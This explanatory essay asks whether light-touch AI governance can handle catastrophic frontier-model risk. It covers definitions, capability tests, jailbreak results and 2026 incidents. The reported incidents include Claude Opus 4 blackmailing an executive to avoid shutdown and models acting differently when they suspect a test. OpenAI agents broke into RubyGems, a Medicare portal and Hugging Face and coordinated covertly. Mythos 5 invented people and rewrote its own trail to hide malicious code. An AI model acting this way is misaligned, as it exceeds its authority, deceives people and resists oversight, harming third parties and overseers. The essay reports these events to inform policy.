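# Can light-touch AI governance manage catastrophic risk without a safety regulator?

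## What do light-touch governance, frontier risk and safety regulator mean?

Under light-touch AI governance, a government manages artificial intelligence through existing laws, voluntary commitments by companies, technical standards and supervised trials, and writes new binding rules only where someone has shown a gap. Supporters also call this approach innovation-first. The main alternative is a safety regulator, a public body with legal power to demand information, set requirements, and restrict or stop an activity on safety grounds. Aviation and medicines have had such bodies for decades. The choice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, because these are the models that might contribute to a catastrophe.

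People use "light-touch" loosely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, applies the word both to the Trump administration's plan for a national law that would override state AI laws and to several of those state laws, because they mostly require developers to publish their safety practices. It is better to separate these disclosure laws from the light-touch approach proper, because a government can legally enforce them against a developer, unlike a voluntary promise.

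### The instruments

Light-touch governance relies mostly on existing law and the regulators who already enforce it. Banking supervisors still oversee a bank that lends by algorithm, and criminal courts can still convict a fraudster who uses a chatbot. India's government takes this approach in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which state that current Indian statutes can deal with many AI risks and that, other things being equal, innovation should come before "cautionary restraint". The weakness is that these regulators mostly oversee uses of AI in their own sector, and a company training a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone uses the model.

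Voluntary commitments are aimed at the developers themselves. In May 2024 leading AI companies, 20 of them by CSIS's count, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Developers usually follow such a promise with a frontier safety framework, a document setting out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The Press Information Bureau concedes that voluntary frameworks lack legal force.

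A technical standard describes an agreed method, such as how to test a model for security flaws, so that firms work the same way and outsiders can compare the results. Firms follow standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product under relaxed or adapted rules, usually for a limited time and with few customers. The firm gets to market sooner, and the regulator sees how the product behaves before setting permanent rules.

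Governments that take this route often add a safety institute, a public body that tests and studies AI models but has no power over developers. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI carries out pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. CSIS lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have agreed to this testing. A developer could decline to sign such an agreement without breaking the law.

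### Which models count as frontier

Defining the frontier by capability is the natural choice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) uses this definition and sets no threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves with the technology. This is awkward for legislators because companies want to know before they start training whether a law will apply, so legislators use a numerical threshold instead.

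California's 2025 disclosure law, SB 53, treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that roughly five to eight companies qualify.

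California's threshold of 10^26 operations for a "frontier model" has quickly become outdated. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish added that a threshold at that level can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended one ten times lower since June. On a plain reading, California's definition therefore excludes some of the most capable models in the world.

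Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training took 90–99% of all training compute when European lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and at the time more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also get large gains from reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Regulators' formulas often don't count the compute used for these methods.

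Another candidate is pretraining loss, a score for how well a model can compress text before any further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on common limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and points out that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Each of these numbers is a proxy for capability, and a law based on one needs regular updates. California's legislature seems to have expected this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

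### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk, in the broad sense, is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or vast economic loss, or of losing control of an AI system. SB 53 has a sharper version. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

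- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The legislature left out information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, and falls in the value of shares.

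Fifty casualties is a low floor, which a single airliner crash can exceed. At the other end, Qiao and colleagues define catastrophic and existential risks as widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival. The world's population is more than a hundred million times larger than 50, and an arrangement that works well near the bottom of that range may be useless near the top. Definitions also differ in the types of harm they count. CSIS found that current US bills all use thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

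Such an outcome can come about in three ways: misuse, accident or loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, as when a novice follows its guidance to make a pathogen. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a model that operators have trusted with a power grid or a hospital network might make an error that spreads before anyone can step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

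The routes call for different precautions. A developer can reduce misuse by screening users, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and protecting the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) from theft. Accidents depend heavily on where and how a customer installs the model, so sector regulators have some control over them. Loss of control could begin during internal deployment, when the developer is using the model inside the company before release, so a check at release could come too late. SB 53's list covers misuse and loss of control well, but an unintended error by a model running a power grid is not a cyberattack, a crime or an escape, so it appears to fall outside the definition however many people it kills.

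### How these risks differ from ordinary product harm

A faulty toaster injures a few people at a time. Complaints accumulate, someone counts them, and the maker recalls the product or pays damages. This way of correcting mistakes works because the harms are frequent, small, and obvious to the people who suffer them.

Catastrophes are rare, so it takes a long time to learn from experience how likely they are. An industry with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.999^10). An industry ten times as dangerous, with a 1% chance each year, still has a 90% chance (0.99^10). Ten years without a disaster is therefore little evidence of which kind of industry it is. Catastrophes are also too large for the usual remedies. Under California's law, a developer can count as a large company with yearly revenue of only half the smallest property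 loss that the law treats as catastrophic.

Some of the harm may be impossible to undo. The clearest example is an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies. Qiao and colleagues conclude that when consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down.

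The developer also sees the danger first, and may be the only one to see it for some time. 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts of its own progress include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above the company's best public model. Outsiders learned of these models because Anthropic chose to publish the charts. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that today "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Labs have commercial incentives to keep it that way.

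These properties do not always occur together. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, most of them far short of catastrophic, so defenders have a record to learn from. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics or loss of control. Policymakers dealing with those risks face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench a bad rule, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen first.

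### The five functions of safety oversight

A regulator's work divides into five functions, and older fields offer a plain example of each.

A safety regulator can **find out** what a developer has built. For example, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may enter a drug factory and examine its records even if the owner objects.

Part of a safety regulator's job is to judge whether a risk is acceptable. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, thought there was too little evidence that the sedative thalidomide was safe and kept asking the manufacturer for more. She had still not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in 1961.

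A safety regulator can **require precautions**. For example, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a dangerous defect in an aircraft part, it can order every US operator of that type of aircraft to inspect or replace the part.

A safety regulator can **stop** an activity. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and kept it grounded until November 2020. China's regulator had grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, which shows that a regulator with this power may not use it promptly.

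One of the five functions is **learning from incidents**. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and publishes its findings, but it can only recommend changes. The FAA decides whether to impose them, so one body need not perform all five functions.

A safety institute can do much of the work of investigating risks and can advise on how to judge them, but it relies on companies' cooperation, which a safety regulator can require.

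### What a public body can compel

Regimes differ in how many of the five functions a government can carry out against a developer's wishes. Licensing is at the opposite end from light-touch governance. It forbids an activity until an authority approves it, as with new medicines. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023.

| Function | Light-touch approach | Disclosure law | Licensing |
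|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | What developers agree to share | Safety plans, test summaries and incident reports | Whatever evidence the authority needs in order to decide |
| Judging | The developer judges | The developer judges, and publishes an account | The authority judges |
| Requiring | Only what existing law already demands | The developer must keep to its own plan | Conditions in the licence |
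| Stopping | Only through powers made for other purposes | As under the light-touch approach | The authority refuses or withdraws the licence |
| Learning | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports of serious incidents | Compulsory reports, which can lead to new conditions |

The middle column follows SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out the law, describes the bargain behind it: companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims.

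Real laws also fall between the columns. Illinois has approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires developers to bring in outside evaluators, which makes dangers easier to detect but doesn't change anyone's power to stop a model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such clause in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. A government could also give itself the power to stop a dangerous model without requiring developers to seek approval first, much as it can order an unsafe car off the road.

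Licensing makes a developer wait while the authority decides, whereas weaker arrangements let the model go ahead and leave the government to catch up. If the harm would be irreversible, that is a strong reason to require the decision first. But licensing also delays safe and useful models, and how much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

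## How strong is the evidence that frontier models could cause a catastrophe?

No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so the case for expecting one rests on indirect evidence. This evidence comes from tests of what models can do and from several cases, which outsiders learned of in 2026, of models doing things nobody had asked for. It is strongest for cyberattacks and more mixed for biological weapons. On loss of control, models clearly do sometimes act against their operators' wishes, but nobody has shown that one could keep doing so for long while people tried to stop it.

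### What models can do in tests

Security researchers measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could finish the challenges that UK AISI rates as expert level. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to the AISI evaluation summarised in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

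The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker who got in would also have to damage something that many people depend on, such as a power grid, and keep the operators from restoring it.

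Models also do well on tests of biological knowledge, but the scores are harder to interpret. On the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), specialists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, describes a small trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give a novice real help, and released it in May 2025 with stricter protections.

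Even with a good plan, laboratory work is hard to do successfully. The research group Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do it in a randomised trial of 153 people, published in February 2026. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to work with viruses, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. This is good evidence that a lack of hands-on skill still limited novices in 2025, but the trial did not test trained biologists or later models.

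A model's safeguards also affect how much help a criminal can get from it. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards in every system it had tested, although finding one in the best-protected models now took its experts hours instead of minutes. Open-weight models tend to have weaker safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

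### Whether models act against their operators

People would lose control of a model only if it were able and inclined to evade oversight. In 2025 Anthropic tested inclination by giving 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately closed off most other options, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no case outside testing.

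Other results are more reassuring. UK AISI gave four Claude models, including Mythos Preview, safety-research tasks and a good opportunity to undermine the work quietly. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that none did so unprompted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in October 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because their capabilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as the models improve.

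### The incidents of 2026

On 11 and 12 May 2026, automated accounts uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the public registry where programmers share Ruby code. The staff closed new registrations for four days. They had no reason to suspect an AI developer. A board member of Ruby Central, the non-profit behind the registry, called the attack a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign", according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026).

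Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the packages to agents running inside OpenAI. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, though anyone could have put it there. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, is more convinced by the agents' similarity to others that had tampered with disused wikis. Both groups fetched similar files using similar tricks, and OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

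The agents appear to have been collecting public information from British council websites, and they ran their own code on a Ruby documentation site to do it. They also tried to use a previously unknown flaw to steal users' API keys, the credentials that let software act on a person's behalf. Kitts and colleagues could not establish whether they succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the tasks were benign. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the company was still investigating on 15 September. RubyGems had reportedly heard nothing from OpenAI before the researchers published. A court might have ordered OpenAI to hand over its logs, but for four months nobody outside the company knew whom to ask, and no safety regulator in the United States or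 Britain had the power to inspect the logs.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. According to documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then found a way to run commands on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The direct harm was slight, because the portal held aggregate figures and the government found that the agent had reached no personal information (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

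The handling of the breach was more worrying. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after searching back through billions of agent runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days later. Ministers were unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, two days before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach.

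Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Authorities can use criminal law to compel a company to answer only once they know that something has happened. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

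The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on hacking tasks. CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models* reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. While trying to solve the tasks, the agents used exposed credentials to get into outside services. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

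Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intruder. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the company's first suspicions to 19 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. The behaviour had begun in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop. The agents had coordinated the attack on a secret message board. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack. But it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out, and they had no power to look further.

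UK AISI discovered a similar problem in its own laboratory later that month. It had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare two practice networks. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, mostly in one long sequence, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

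At its worst, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI was partly to blame, because errors in some prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But the agent also broke the rules in other runs, where it had all the instructions it needed.

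The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and ended every run within an hour. AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted the other people affected. It also brought in CAISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the model developers, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

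AISI could establish the facts quickly because it had run the test and held the logs. It could not have ordered Anthropic to change or withdraw the model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that a company will disclose its own incidents.

### How much the sceptics get right

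Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the fullest sceptical cases in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before it changes much. They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because firms and regulators there want proof of reliability first, and that this leaves time to find failures while they are small.

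Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse, because the same request may be harmless or criminal depending on context. They would rely more on defences outside the model, such as email filters and faster repair of software flaws. They consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, and expect ordinary engineering, such as limited permissions and monitoring, to contain a misbehaving system.

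Much of what happened in 2026 fits this view. None of the four incidents is known to have injured anyone, and ordinary defences did much to stop them. Mythos 5 did not solve its challenge in any run where it broke the rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, studied the Hugging Face attack with input from nearly 700 corporate security chiefs. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the Alliance's findings temper fears of an AI that can hack anything. But AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

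The argument about slow adoption holds up less well. It concerns customers, but OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own research environment, with internet access, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust them. Monitoring also worked worse than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires, since OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach in its records.

Sceptics can also object that testers get alarming results by removing a model's safeguards. AISI stresses that the public cannot use the models as tested, so its 10 bad runs out of 122 are a poor guide to ordinary use. However, the test conditions were fairly close to those inside a laboratory. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 without its safety filters to invited outside organisations for defensive security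 work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Tests can also understate the danger, because models increasingly recognise them. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result may show only that the model recognised the test. The same caution applies to AISI's finding that no Claude model sabotaged safety research.

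UK AISI ran into this problem when it replayed the July scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also produced more remarks about being in a test, so it is hard to tell how much safer they are. Mythos 5 itself attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real, unrelated person, which counts against the reassuring explanation that it was treating the scenario as a game.

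A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. The Record notes that Anthropic's own research has often found such logs inaccurate. Outsiders also saw only a summary of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a smaller model. At one point the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved deceiving people and breaking into accounts.

### How likely must a catastrophe be before precaution pays?

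Forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ widely. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of all people within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was about 2% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 12% among AI specialists, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

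Forecasts on narrower questions are more useful for policy. In 2025 the same institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology how likely people were to cause an epidemic, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of them expected a model to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. The estimate fell back to 0.4% on the assumption that governments would also require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers would protect their models better.

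A precaution pays for itself, on average, when the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability exceeds the cost. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so 100,000 deaths would count as a $1 trillion loss. Cutting the annual risk of losing that many lives from 1.5% to 0.4% would be worth about $11 billion a year, and a measure costing $1 billion a year would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If a disaster caused only $1 billion in harm, the minimum in California's definition, the same measure would have to prevent one every year to break even.

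The case for burdensome precautions depends on the largest harms. Licensing delays useful models, so it takes a higher probability of catastrophe to justify than incident reporting does. Any precaution does less good if a dangerous foreign or open-weight model remains available. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound method for estimating such probabilities, and they are right that the estimates are guesses. But a government that declines to act is guessing too, because it assumes that precautions would reduce the risk too little to matter.

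A few years without a disaster is weak evidence of safety in any industry where disasters are rare. It is even weaker evidence for AI, because the models keep changing. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so models with its hacking ability have a record of only eight months. Qiao and colleagues think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

Near misses are a better guide because there are more of them, but people can learn only from those they hear about. Of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The RubyGems attack was recognized as an AI incident because volunteers searched public packages and the agents had put "oai" in the names.

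## What is the case for governing frontier AI without a safety regulator?

The case begins with a presumption that people should be free to try new things. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls this permissionless innovation. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach, in which innovators need approval before they create anything. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Much of the dispute over frontier models is about whether they already pose such a threat.

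The British government made a similar argument in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles in their own fields. It chose not to put the principles into law at first, because it worried that rigid requirements would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new developments.

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The order also says the scheme should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto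 Licensing System* calls the result "voluntary" in name only.

The White House's 2026 proposal for a national AI law is less hands-off than its reputation suggests. In five of its seven parts, the White House asks Congress for new federal action on subjects such as child safety and fraud, according to *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The proposal's main deregulatory provisions cover frontier AI development, where a catastrophe is most likely to start.

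Supporters of this approach rely on five main claims. All five are reasonable for ordinary harms, but some are much weaker for catastrophic ones.

### Regulators know too little to write good rules

A regulator that writes detailed rules has to choose tests or thresholds before anyone knows which ones matter, and companies then have to meet them even if they turn out to be useless. Thierer (2023) concludes in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* that top-down mandates are unlikely to work for AI.

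There is good evidence that laws on fast-changing technology can soon become outdated. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also point to SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

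The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, extends the argument from writing rules to government vetting of models, which it opposes on the grounds that nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that the methods are immature but draw a different conclusion. They would regulate the five to ten American companies at the frontier instead of particular models, and a company could qualify based on its annual spending on AI research. At least for now, the regulator would mainly work to reduce uncertainty about the risks. On this view, a government's ignorance is a reason to give it the power to inspect. The government is also ignorant partly because it lacks that power, as the RubyGems attack showed.

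Inspectors have to understand what they find, and Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who do. Lorica, who writes about AI for practitioners, thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and would rather apply existing law sector by sector. But he doesn't trust companies to assess their own work either, and he supports incident reporting and independent testing. The shortage of expertise is a good argument against detailed technical rules, even for catastrophic risks, but a poor one against collecting information.

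### Delay does harm too

Safety rules can cause deaths by holding back something useful. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power, arguing that excessive regulation made it too expensive to compete and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented.

AI could also prevent harm, sometimes with the same capabilities that make it dangerous. A model that finds software flaws can help a criminal break into a hospital's systems or help the hospital fix the flaws first. Trump's order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. A regulator that kept a model from everyone would also keep it from these defenders.

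Opponents of licensing often point to medicines. Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs of one main type in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number of experimental drugs in testing had risen from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. These figures illustrate the worry that an approval system may not speed up when there is more to approve, though they don't show that the FDA was slow, because more of the candidates may have failed.

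Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on its length. Suppose a new model would be worth $24 billion a year to its users, so each month of waiting costs them $2 billion. Precautions against an epidemic were worth about $11 billion a year, based on the biosecurity experts' estimates in the previous section. A month's delay would be well worth it if it provided a year of that protection, but a year's delay would not.

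Delay is therefore a serious objection to slow licensing, even when the risk is catastrophic. It is a much weaker objection to a short hold on a model that has failed a test, and almost no objection to reporting and inspection, which can go on while the developer works.

### Existing law covers most harms

Thierer (2025) told a House of Representatives subcommittee that states could continue to police harmful uses of AI under general laws after the harm occurs. He called the American approach "try-first" and the European one "regulate-first". Trump's order similarly directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

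David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science and technology council, would rely on the courts and the market. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, and that he told them to stop asking for an approval process. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

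Existing law probably covers most AI harms by number. But general laws mostly apply after the harm has happened, when a court can't undo a catastrophe or make a company pay for all the damage.

Releasing a dangerous model may also be legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a developer could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning, even though the release might have caused serious harm.

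Supporters can reply that the threat of punishment makes companies careful in advance. This is true of dangers that a company can foresee and expects to survive. But even Thierer, one of the best-known advocates of permissionless innovation, doesn't leave frontier models entirely to general law. He told the subcommittee that CAISI and its parent agency should oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and funding. His aim was to keep the states out, and he didn't say what the extra authority should be.

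### Soft rules can change faster than statutes

Soft law means guidelines, standards and commitments that no court enforces. Its supporters know that it's weak. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, calls soft law perhaps the worst form of governance except for all the others, adapting Churchill's remark about democracy. The pacing problem is technology's tendency to move faster than the law. A standards body can revise a test as soon as experts see it no longer works, while California's legislature would have needed a new bill to change the cost threshold in SB 1047.

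Making rules easy to change also makes them easy to drop. Liu (2026) recounts in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* how the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight and turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which focuses less on safety and more on security. The Biden administration had also proposed requiring developers to report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. The department abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

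Voters are entitled to change policy by changing governments, and a statute can outlast its usefulness. But a legislature can get most of the speed of soft law without giving up enforcement. It can write the duty to test into a statute and let an agency update the definitions and methods. It can also write a rule that takes effect only when a model exceeds a set level of danger. Winter and Bullock favour both approaches, but acknowledge that giving officials this much discretion weakens democratic control.

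Soft law is a good way to set testing methods but a bad way to require testing. A company is most tempted to drop a voluntary safeguard when a competitor is about to overtake it, which may also be when the safeguard matters most.

### Restraint at home hands the lead to rivals

Thierer told Congress that the United States needs a single national framework to compete with China. He compared letting each state write its own AI rules to the country shooting itself in the foot. A safety version of this argument is that if democracies slow down and authoritarian states don't, the most dangerous models may still appear, but in countries with less public scrutiny.

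Countries with few frontier developers have a different problem. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk. It also warns that doing nothing would leave Britain with few tools to protect its citizens. It concludes that frontier models seem powerful enough to need rules of their own.

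Competition can also make companies less careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) mathematically models a company that supplies an AI model and the firms that build products on it. Each company invests in safety, but the amount it chooses differs from what would be best for the industry as a whole. A legal minimum can raise the supplier's investment, but one that is too strict can drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis is theoretical, so a government can't use it to determine where to set the minimum.

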